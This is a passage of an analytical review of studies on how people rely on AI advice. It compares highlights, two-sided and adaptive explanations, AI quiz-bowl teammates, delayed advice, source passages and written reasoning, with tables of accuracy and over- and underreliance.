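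Competition may also have widened the gap between the expert groups. When a player with the selector answered first and was correct, the others in the room lost their chance to score on that question.

Experts with the selector beat the AI alone, but they might not have if the same AI guesser had used a better rule for timing its answers. Autopilot's rule was simple, and timing makes a large difference. In tests with another AI guesser, Rodriguez and colleagues found that a fixed confidence threshold earned an average of 0.013 expected wins per question, a trained neural network earned 0.302, and perfect timing would have earned 0.502.

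The experiment also cannot show complementary performance, because no group played without the AI. Even the crowd workers who got no explanations saw its guess. Experts with the selector beat the AI, but the study gives no direct evidence of how they would have scored on these questions without its help.

People who had only Autopilot could have matched the AI by answering with its guess whenever it turned red, but both experts and crowd workers scored lower than the AI. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that people in the other groups were not just copying the AI, and that the explanations helped them decide when to follow it. The result shows that people with Autopilot often departed from its advice and that this lowered their scores, which suggests underreliance or slow reactions.

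#### What the selector preferred to show

In the expert tournament, the selector came to show question highlights most often, followed by evidence and then alternatives, rather than always showing everything. This order matches the ranking for experts in 2019, although the later study used a different AI and a different way of choosing the highlights.

The two studies agree, which makes it more likely that highlights are useful to experts in this game. But the selector was maximising a score that rewards speed, and the 2019 study found that highlights make people answer sooner. The selector could have chosen highlights as much because they speed up answers as because they help people judge the AI's guesses.

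The selector needed about 60 questions to reach this ranking. Before that, it favoured alternatives, perhaps because players found a list of guesses easiest to understand at first. The crowd workers' game ended after 60 questions, so their selectors may have had too few questions to learn from. The same problem would arise in an interface for occasional users. Feng and Boyd-Graber had hoped to train one selector on both groups, to see whether it would choose different aids for each, but the game was too hard for crowd workers to play against experts.

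### Language models as teammates

Early quiz-bowl systems competed against people as well as helping them. A system by Rodriguez and colleagues lost 145–345 to strong human players in 2016, and a redesigned version won 260–215 a year later. Carroll (2026) reports in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that at a 2019 match against four champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the computer buzzed in at least as quickly and accurately as they did. Since then, language models have enabled AI teammates to write their own reasons for an answer.

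In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how experienced players work with such teammates. They ran 24 matches in two tournaments, with 23 people in nine teams and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Before playing, each team drafted two agents, which it knew only by nicknames. The study didn't test highlights, but it separately measured whether players let an AI act without checking its answer and whether they accepted an answer after seeing it. The earlier quiz-bowl studies had mixed these two decisions together.

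#### Letting the AI answer by itself

In the first part of each round, any human or AI player could interrupt the question and answer for the team. After a wrong answer, the whole team lost points and was shut out. Teams could therefore mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one team's AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was "Christ", and the team muted the AI.

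The matches produced 387 such delegation decisions. People answered wrongly on 20.0% of their interruptions and the AIs on 29.4% of theirs. To judge the muting, Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have earned if it had left its AIs active. They also calculated the best moment to mute, using knowledge of the questions that no team had. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and together the teams achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. The teams muted at exactly the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of the decisions came too late.

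Teams that muted an AI late kept trusting it after it had started losing them points. But when teams muted too early, they did so almost ten questions too soon on average in a 20-question game. The remaining team, which was strong at quiz bowl, muted too readily and lost the benefit of its AIs' correct answers. These figures are estimates, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered.

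#### Accepting an answer after seeing it

A team that answered correctly in the first phase earned a bonus question with three parts. For each part, the people first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw their two AIs' answers, confidence scores and written explanations, and gave a final answer. This two-step design produced 1,440 adoption decisions.

| Whose answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
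| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs for each part | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were better than their first answers and those of a typical AI. They also beat the score a team would have got by picking the right AI whenever one of the two was right. In 5.5% of cases, teams found the correct answer when neither they nor the AIs had given it at first, sometimes using information in the explanations.

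Two features of the design make the gain larger than it might be elsewhere. The writers aimed for questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Teams also earned no points for their first answers, so they may have put less effort into them than they would have without AI help.

Overreliance and underreliance both look rare in this study. People who were wrong at first failed to switch 3.9% of the time when a correct answer was available from an AI (underreliance). People who were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time (overreliance). These rates are approximate because the paper's case counts, 998 for underreliance and 666 for overreliance, add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, even though an initial answer can't be both right and wrong.

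Most of these cases were also easy. In about half of all decisions, the people had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. They had little to lose by doing so. The harder cases look quite different:

| Situation | Cases | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People were wrong but unsure, and kept their answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| People were wrong and confident, and kept their answer | 178 | 16.9% |
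| People were wrong, one AI agreed with them and the other was right, and they kept their answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| People were right, at least one AI agreed with them, and they switched to a wrong answer | 604 | 0.5% |
| People were right, neither AI agreed with them, and they switched to a wrong answer | 62 | 12.9% |

An AI that repeats a person's mistake can make that mistake very hard to correct, even when a second AI offers the right answer. With only 31 such cases, the rate of underreliance could well be 45% or 80%, but it is clearly far above the average. People who were sure of a wrong answer also kept it about 15 times as often as people who were unsure. A team's overall rate of underreliance therefore depends heavily on how often its members think they know the answer, which is one reason to be careful when comparing experts with novices.

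#### How teams chose between answers

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for changing their answers. In 55% of the cases with a real choice, the teams followed an answer that both AIs agreed on, and they were right every time. But the analysis left out cases where neither the people nor the AIs had the correct answer, so it makes agreement between AIs look safer than it is.

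When teams changed their answer for other reasons, they relied on their own knowledge in 75% of cases and were right 91% of the time. They rarely relied on the AIs' confidence scores. The published percentages imply only about 11 such decisions, six of them right, which is too few to judge the scores. However, Gor and colleagues also report that picking the more confident AI worked little better than chance when people and AIs disagreed. A score of 93% from one AI may not mean the same as 93% from another.

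The researchers also measured 57 features of the written explanations. People tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used similar words to the question, but neither feature was a good sign that the answer was correct. An understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by GPT-4o, were better signs. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature that ranked highly for both correctness and people's choices.

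Highlights may have a similar effect, because colouring the words that a question shares with a piece of evidence makes their similarity easy to see, and players seem to find such similarity persuasive even when the answer is wrong. But the evidence for this is indirect, because the players saw written explanations rather than highlights. Gor and colleagues also didn't vary the explanations at random, so those that quoted the question may have come from particular agents or accompanied easier questions.

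When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Teams had no information about the AIs beforehand, so they must have learned from watching them play, reading their explanations, or both. Reviewers and moderators, who rarely get such quick feedback, might not improve in the same way.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. One strong team rejected too many of the AIs' right answers, one weak team accepted too many wrong ones, and teams of middling skill had the best balance. Yet the paper reports that highly skilled players were better at judging the AIs than less skilled players were. All 23 participants were experienced players, so the study can't show how novices would do with the same teammates. Nine teams are also too few to establish how skill at quiz bowl relates to skill at using AI.

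## Highlighting both sides, adapting to confidence and delaying the advice

On beer reviews, highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer led people to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Researchers have tried to prevent this by also highlighting the evidence against the answer, changing the highlights when the AI is unsure, and making people think about the text before they see the advice. With these designs, people often accept fewer wrong answers, but they usually reject more right ones too, and accuracy seldom improves.

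### Two-sided highlights

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the case for a second highlight colour with a book review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. The AI classified it as positive with 62.7% confidence. Highlighting the ending in another colour gives people who skim a reason to keep reading.

In the pilot on beer reviews, two-sided highlights increased people's acceptance of wrong answers less than one-sided highlights did. But they also helped less when the classifier was right, and people did slightly better overall with one-sided highlights.

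The main study found no significant difference in accuracy between one-sided and two-sided highlights (p = .40 for beer reviews and .42 for book reviews). If scores varied about as much in both groups, the test result for beer implies that accuracy was roughly 0.7 percentage points higher with one-sided highlights. The true difference could plausibly range from 2.4 points higher to one point lower.

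On beer reviews, people were more accurate with one-sided highlights when the AI was right and with two-sided highlights when it was wrong. The result for cases where the AI was wrong is based on only eight reviews, and the researchers report no significance test for it, but the pilot results were in the same direction.

The trade-off probably arises because most reviews contain some words that favour the other label. A glowing review might include a complaint about the price, for example. Two-sided highlights draw attention to that complaint even when "positive" is the right answer, so they can raise needless doubts. Participants were also less likely to call two-sided highlights useful.

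### Adaptive highlights

The pilot suggested adaptive highlights as a compromise. These add the second colour only when the AI's confidence is low and mistakes are more likely. Bansal and colleagues compare this to an efficient assistant who admits doubts and argues for alternatives only when unsure.

They set the switching point at the AI's median confidence, which was 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews. This split each set of 50 reviews in half, with the same result for both:

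| AI's confidence | Highlights | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | One-sided | 24 | 1 |
| Below the median | Two-sided | 18 | 7 |

People therefore saw evidence for the other label on seven of the AI's eight mistakes, while 24 of its 42 right answers kept their one-sided highlights. Someone who followed the AI on the 25 reviews where it was more confident would get 24 right. To reach 90%, or 45 correct answers, they would need 21 of the other 25. The AI got 18 of those right, so they would have to correct at least three of its seven mistakes, plus one more for each right answer they overruled.

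Compared with one-sided highlights, adaptive highlights made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended. On beer reviews, people with adaptive highlights were more accurate than those with one-sided highlights when the AI was wrong, and more accurate than those with two-sided highlights when it was right. These effects were smaller on book reviews.

Overall accuracy, however, did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score (p = .31 for beer and .28 for books). The same was true on the law-school questions, which used written explanations (p = .87).

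The median was a convenient threshold, but not necessarily the best one. An answer with a calibrated score of 85% is probably right, yet people still saw the evidence against it. A lower threshold would raise fewer needless doubts, but more wrong answers would probably appear with one-sided highlights. The researchers left the search for a better threshold to later work.

### Why lower agreement did not raise accuracy

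Bansal and colleagues suggest two obstacles. The first is that adaptive highlights give no warning when the AI is confident and wrong, because people see a high score and only the evidence that supports the mistake. Each set had only one such review, so these mistakes could lower a person's accuracy by at most two percentage points. With the same error rate among confident answers, a company that processed 10,000 of them would have 400 such mistakes, though a rate based on one review is only a rough guide.

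The second obstacle is that people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. Even in the half where the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 of 25 reviews. Suppose two-sided highlights make people 20 percentage points less likely to accept any answer in that half, whether right or wrong. The average person then corrects 1.4 more mistakes but overrules 3.6 more right answers, and so classifies about two fewer reviews correctly overall.

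More generally, if the AI's accuracy is p and there are two labels, making people more sceptical raises team accuracy only if

fall in w > [p / (1 − p)] × fall in r,

where r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. In the less confident half, w has to fall about 2.6 times as much as r. For an AI that is right 84% of the time, the ratio is 5.25, and for one that is right 95% of the time, it is 19. As classifiers improve, general scepticism becomes more costly, and a design has to help people doubt the right cases.

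The adaptive switch gives people no new information about which cases those are, because it depends only on the confidence score, which is already on the screen. Any further help has to come from the words highlighted in the second colour.

### Highlights picked by a person

Bansal and colleagues also tested the adaptive design with the hand-picked phrases. Compared with LIME's highlights, accuracy was slightly higher on beer reviews (p = .19) and slightly lower on book reviews (p = .43), but neither difference was significant.

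Participants nevertheless preferred the hand-picked phrases. On beer reviews, 53% rated them useful, compared with 38% for the adaptive highlights from LIME. On book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. More people also found the AI's help as a whole useful with hand-picked highlights than with only a confidence score (70% compared with 57% on beer reviews, and 65% compared with 49% on book reviews). The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not test them for significance.

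The researcher had chosen these phrases to be convincing, which may explain why people liked them without becoming more accurate. When the AI was wrong, its answer still came with the most convincing phrase available. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound, and that making explanations as convincing as possible may be a poor goal.

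### Highlights tailored to the reader

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, got a better result by changing which highlights stood out. They used film reviews and a BERT model, which they trained on only 200 examples so that it would make enough mistakes. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. LIME picked the ten most influential words in each review, and the interface coloured them blue if they favoured a positive label and red if they favoured a negative one, with darker shades for stronger influence.

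In the first experiment, some participants started with ten sample reviews, for which they either wrote down the words they considered important or said whether they agreed with the AI's highlights. A small model learned from these choices to predict which words in new reviews each person would consider relevant. The interface then turned the other highlighted words grey but kept them visible so that people could still see what had influenced the AI.

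In two experiments with 118 and 161 people, Lai and colleagues found evidence that these selective highlights reduced overreliance and improved decisions compared with the original two-colour highlights. In the second experiment, the preferences came from a panel of similar people, so participants didn't have to supply their own. Some of the benefits seemed to come from the act of giving input, which also increased participants' workload.

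The grey words may have helped because the remaining colours agreed more often with the correct label. The display combined the AI's reasons with people's own sense of which words matter. But if a model relies on an irrelevant word, turning that word grey could make the clearest sign of a bad model less noticeable.

The first experiment also favoured designs that reduce acceptance, because the AI was wrong on half of the 20 reviews. Rejecting one more wrong answer therefore made up for rejecting one more right answer. At the model's normal accuracy of 85.2%, the acceptance rate for wrong answers would have to fall almost six times as much as the rate for right answers for the gains to offset the losses.

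While collecting people's views on the AI's highlights, Lai and colleagues noticed that people tended to call a word unimportant if it went against the review's overall sentiment, even when the word was coloured correctly. Some readers of two-sided highlights may dismiss opposing words in the same way. If they have already misjudged the review, they could dismiss the words that would have corrected them.

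### Written arguments for both answers

Large language models can write an argument for each answer, which gives people more information than highlights in a second colour. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Participants judged whether claims that people had written to fool others in a game were true or false.

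One group saw ChatGPT's answer with a one-sided written explanation. Another saw one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false, but not ChatGPT's answer. Each group had 16 people, who each judged 20 claims. The table separates claims by whether the answer in the one-sided explanation was right.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
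|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

Seeing both arguments instead of one made people significantly more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong and significantly less accurate when it was right. Their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (d′), roughly estimated from the group averages, was almost the same in both cases. The second argument therefore seems only to have made people less willing to adopt ChatGPT's answer.

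ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time. At that accuracy, the figures imply that people who saw both arguments would be right on about 69% of claims, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues measured for one-sided explanations. Showing both arguments would raise people's accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. The study doesn't separate the effect of adding the opposing argument from the effect of leaving out ChatGPT's answer, because the two-sided version did both.

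A language model can invent evidence in a written argument, whereas highlights only mark words already in the text, though they can still mislead by what they leave out. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Both arguments sounded convincing, and some participants chose the wrong one.

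In other cases, ChatGPT failed to argue both sides, which was a useful clue. When prompted to refute a true claim, it sometimes generated text confirming the claim instead. In about 27% of their explanations for their decisions, participants said both arguments had led to the same answer. In about 42%, they said they had compared how convincing the two arguments were. Newer models might write better arguments for the wrong side, which would make both strategies less reliable.

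*Human-AI Complementarity* tested opposing arguments when the AI is unsure, the situation adaptive highlights were designed for. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences written by Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them.

Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the first group but fell significantly on the second. Showing them two complete cases for opposite verdicts removed both the benefit and the harm, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unassisted people on either group. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the two arguments.

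A second opinion can also make people more sceptical of an AI's advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants saw an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion from other people or another AI model. The second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and in some cases reduced appropriate reliance. This study, like the two on fact-checking, did not test word highlights.

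### Contrasts aimed at expected mistakes

In most contrastive designs, the alternative is the answer that the model ranks second, but people may be considering a different one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, trained a separate model to predict which answer people would probably choose, and then explained why the AI's answer was better. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in prose.

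The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists every reason for pilates, including its intensity and indoor setting. The contrastive version says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

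The analysis covered 628 people. Each chose exercises for 14 characters, with or without the AI. Before and after that, they chose exercises for five more characters without help. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right 71.4% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of its wrong suggestions that people accepted.

| What people saw | Accuracy during the task | Overreliance | Later accuracy without help |
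|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with their own choice, made first | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations, but they accepted just as many wrong suggestions. Contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise also left overreliance about the same, at 54%. People in this study hardly changed how they used the AI's advice, so the contrast didn't replace overreliance with underreliance.

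The contrasts in this design were unlikely to expose errors, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually worse. In a review with only two labels, however, the second colour always supports the right answer when the AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing contrasts in which the alternative is better than the AI's choice.

Their results also show that it is hard to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help rejected its suggestion about 43% of the time but chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, so about two thirds of their rejections ended in another wrong choice. People without the AI chose the best exercise for 29% of the same characters.

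### Judging before seeing the advice

Seeing the AI's answer first can anchor people's judgment. Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a problem before they can adopt the AI's answer. An interface might ask people for their own decision first, delay the advice or show it only on request.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs of this kind with two simple ways of presenting advice with an explanation, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could reject the designs that work best against overreliance.

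Some forcing designs show an explanation but withhold the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that this still gives people reasons for only one option. One-sided highlights would have the same problem, because colouring only the positive words in a review reveals which label the AI prefers. Two-sided highlights without a recommendation would avoid this, but the review experiments always showed the AI's answer.

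Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't always make them accept fewer wrong suggestions. In the exercise study, people who chose first accepted 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, about the same share as those who saw the advice immediately. After they chose, the AI explained why its choice was better than theirs, and Buçinca and colleagues think this contrast made the explanation more persuasive. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the same kind of contrast before deciding.

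*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice in three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, the AI's advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's first decision. People then followed it less often than when they saw it from the start. In another, people who had to ask for a similarity rating also followed the AI less, but those who asked for a simple verdict followed it more.

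None of these designs significantly changed overall accuracy. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, so accepting less of its advice would have raised accuracy only if the acceptance rate fell more than 12 times as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then reject more correct advice.

There is little comparable evidence for text classification. Two-step designs are common in research on reliance, but if every group in a study answers before seeing the AI's advice, the study can't show whether answering first helps. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies of interventions reported positive effects on appropriate reliance, five reported negative effects and six reported no clear effect.

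The beer reviews show roughly what delayed advice would involve. According to Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, people working alone would disagree with the AI on about 15 of the 50 reviews. The AI would be right on eight of these and the person on seven, so a disagreement gives almost no clue about who is right. To reach 90% accuracy, people would have to settle 11 of the 15 correctly. They would also miss the one review, on average, that they and the AI both got wrong, because an interface that gives advice only when they disagree would show nothing. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an AI could present arguments against an answer even when it agrees with the person, which might catch such shared mistakes.

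### Partial explanations and the cost in time

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two tests of this. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

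Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main benefit had come from extra thinking, partial explanations should have done better. Full explanations may have worked best because people could check these solutions, for example by adding up the lengths of a path. Highlights on a review don't allow such a check, so the result may not apply to them.

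Forcing designs can also take longer, and highlights may lose more of their benefit because some people use them to read faster. People can't do that if they have to judge the whole review before the colours appear. Bansal and colleagues warn that delaying advice may rule out any gain in speed, and speed often determines what the work costs.

In their study, people took about 17 seconds per review, or 14 minutes for 50 reviews. If they needed another five seconds to look at the advice and reconsider, showing it on every review would add about four minutes, or 29%. Showing it only on the 15 or so reviews where the person and the AI disagreed would add 75 seconds, or 9%.

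## Passages and written reasons that readers can check

Two-sided and adaptive highlights only colour words that the reader can already see. An interface can instead add new text, such as an argument for the AI's answer or a passage from a source document. In experiments with factual questions, passages helped people reject wrong answers, because a sentence or two can be enough to check a fact. Written arguments more often made people accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

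### Arguments for law-school answers

The law-school test by Bansal and colleagues had 20 questions. The AI, a RoBERTa model trained on similar questions, got 65% of them right, and unaided people in a pilot got 67%. People took about a minute per question, compared with 17 seconds per review.

The explanations in this test were prose, with no highlighting of the question. People wrote them because the researchers found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. One researcher took the explanation of each correct answer from a prep book and shortened it to at most two sentences. The book gave no arguments for the other options, so the researchers wrote one for each in the same style. So when the model chose a wrong option, participants read a competent argument for it. None of the arguments included information about how the model had reached its answer.

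People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than the AI alone and were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding an argument for the AI's answer made no significant difference (p = .64). When the AI was wrong, people did worse with the argument than without it. The pattern matches the beer review results, but it comes from a test of persuasive writing, so it is weak evidence on whether highlights would help with such questions.

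Of the participants who saw arguments for the two leading options, 66% found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score. But among participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 2% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 17% for reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took too much effort. To find the flaw in an argument for a wrong option, a reader has to work through the logic of the question, which is most of the work of answering it.

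### Passages for factual questions

In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) got a better result with questions that people had typed into Google. Their AI searched Wikipedia and took a short answer from one of the passages it found. Crowd workers then accepted or rejected the answer. Each of the seven groups had 75 workers, and each worker judged 40 questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which means that accepting every answer would score 50%.

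People judged 57.2% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 68.1% when they also saw a confidence score, and 77.6% when they saw a paragraph from Wikipedia as well. The table gives the results for four groups. The share of right answers accepted can be calculated from the other published figures.

| What people got with the answer | Right answers accepted (r) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | Accuracy | d′ |
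|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 76% | 40% | 68.1% | 1.0 |
| Confidence and one sentence, spoken | 85% | 34% | 75.6% | 1.5 |
| Confidence and one sentence, written | 81% | 32% | 74.7% | 1.4 |
| Confidence and a paragraph, written | 85% | 30% | 77.6% | 1.6 |

When people saw passages, they accepted more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so the gain should not depend on the AI's accuracy. The same should be true of the gain for film genres.

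However, part of the gain in the headline comparison could come from reading instead of listening, because the groups without passages listened to a synthetic voice while the group that scored 77.6% read its paragraphs on a screen. The fairest comparison is between the two spoken groups in the table, where adding one sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points (p < .01) and significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. A spoken paragraph, which lasted 30 to 40 seconds, was not significantly better than confidence alone.

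González and colleagues suggest that passages worked here, when explanations had failed for reviews, because one good passage can show that a factual answer is correct. In a beer review, a highlighted compliment about the smell doesn't establish that the review is positive, since a complaint about the taste may follow. People can also judge a review without help, but without a passage they would have to look up a fact they don't know. Quiz-bowl novices seemed to benefit more from evidence snippets than from highlights, although the snippets revealed the AI's guess.

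#### How passages misled people

Even with a written paragraph, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers. Most of the mistakes came from the same set of about 30% of the questions, which González and colleagues examined one by one.

In 60% to 65% of these cases, the passage made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" with 37% confidence. Many people accepted this answer, although the passage described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and friar and didn't mention adoption.

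In another 30% to 35%, the passage shared wording with the question. One question asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. The AI answered 30, but its passage gave 30 as the total for the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted 30 although the passage included the correct number.

Among people who read paragraphs and gave usable feedback, 40% suggested highlighting the key parts. Highlighting might save time. But in the baseball example, software that highlights the words a passage shares with the question would have marked "teams" and "National League", which might have reinforced the mistake.

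Before the experiment, the researchers also removed questions that the AI had answered correctly with irrelevant evidence, which made the passages look somewhat better than they would in everyday use. For example, the AI correctly named the actor who plays Oscar in *The Office*, but its passage said only that he was a Cuban-American actor and comedian. A careful reader might reject that correct answer because the passage doesn't support it. Participants didn't have to replace the answers they rejected, so the study doesn't show whether they could correct the errors they spotted.

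### Explaining what a comment implies

For toxic comments, the missing information is often what the comment implies. *BiasX* gives the example of someone telling a woman to get "one of the boys" to carry something too heavy for her. A written explanation can name the group the comment targets and the stereotype it implies.

In the *BiasX* experiment, 454 crowd workers reviewed 30 posts and chose one of four actions for each, from allowing it to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic in subtle ways, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, and others saw explanations written by the researchers.

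| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| By GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| By the researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations helped with both kinds of difficult post. GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference overall, partly because only 60% of them were right about the subtly toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two websites. Only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

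The human-written explanations were always right, and they practically gave the answer by stating whether a post was prejudiced. The gain therefore shows that people can use correct information about a post's meaning, but not that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. A newer model would give fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones may be just as convincing. GPT-4 was already right about 80% of the subtly toxic posts, according to the paper.

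People also took four to five seconds longer per post with explanations than the median of 10.6 seconds without them. This was true even when the interface named only the targeted group, in one or two words, so people seem to have spent the extra time thinking rather than reading. But their accuracy with the group name alone was no better than with no explanation (61.7%).

### Highlights that help people compare texts

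Highlights can work more like evidence if they mark the text a reader needs to compare. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 271 crowd workers in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. Participants read a short summary and had up to three minutes to decide which of three news articles it described. This task stood in for jobs such as matching a scientific paper to a suitable reviewer. A model scored each article's similarity to the summary.

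On 12 of the 16 questions, all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. The model gave the right article the highest score on a third of these hard questions, no better than guessing. One group saw only the scores. The others also saw one of four kinds of highlights:

- SHAP highlights, which marked the words that raised or lowered the model's score
- the three sentences that a summarising model considered most important in each article
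- sentences that shared the most wording with each sentence of the summary
- sentences closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary

The researchers designed the last two methods for this task. Each sentence of the summary had its own colour, which also marked the matching sentences in the articles. Phrases that appeared in both texts had the darkest shade.

| Highlights | Accuracy on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
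|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | less than with none |
| Key sentences | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Closest in meaning | 58.6% | 32.9 |

Both general-purpose methods made people significantly less accurate, while both methods designed for the task made them significantly more accurate. In one question, the articles were about a volcano in Chile, and only the correct article mentioned rising river levels. SHAP and the summarising model did not highlight that detail clearly. The methods designed for the task highlighted it, so people could compare it directly with the summary.

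Accuracy with SHAP was close to the model's own 33.3%. People may have followed the model's scores more often when they saw reasons for them, or the many coloured words may have distracted them from the details. Kim and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations. More people complained of too many highlights with SHAP than with any other method.

In every group with highlights, most participants said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy had fallen. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), written by two of the researchers, describes people as "more confident" with standard explanations, but the study didn't compare people's confidence in their decisions with and without highlights. A safer conclusion is that people can't tell from experience whether highlights help them. The article also describes an experiment in which explanations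 from LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve professional fraud analysts' decisions compared with showing them only the model's score.

### Highlights and written reasoning side by side

Few studies compare highlights and prose on the same task. *AI Knows Best?*, the 2025 tutoring study, did so with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited online. They judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere and directed at effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied the labels, highlights and written reasons. Every participant judged 20 responses with each version of the interface, and the AI was right on 16 of them.

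These figures combine both groups of participants. In the row without AI, "accepted" means that people's own label matched the AI's.

| What people saw | Right labels accepted (r) | Wrong labels accepted (w) | Accuracy | d′ | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 53% | 71% | 0.7 | 7 |
| AI's label | 83% | 71% | 72% | 0.4 | 6 |
| Label and highlights | 85% | 72% | 73% | 0.4 | 12 |
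| Label and reasoning | 86% | 77% | 74% | 0.4 | 11 |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 88% | 78% | 75% | 0.4 | 12 |

Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to accept both right and wrong labels. Highlights had no significant effect on acceptance of either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Seeing the AI's label alone seems to have made people worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and adding highlights or written reasoning did not fix this.

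The highlights may have given readers little chance to spot mistakes. They marked phrases that met the standard for good praise, but three of the AI's four mistakes in each set came from labelling good responses ineffective. GPT-4 probably highlighted little or nothing in those responses, so readers would have had few or no marked phrases to question, as with toxic comments.

People needed only about seven seconds to judge a response by themselves, and explanations added about five seconds compared with seeing the label alone. Reading and checking the reasons would have taken nearly as long as doing the task twice.

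### When checking costs less than redoing the task

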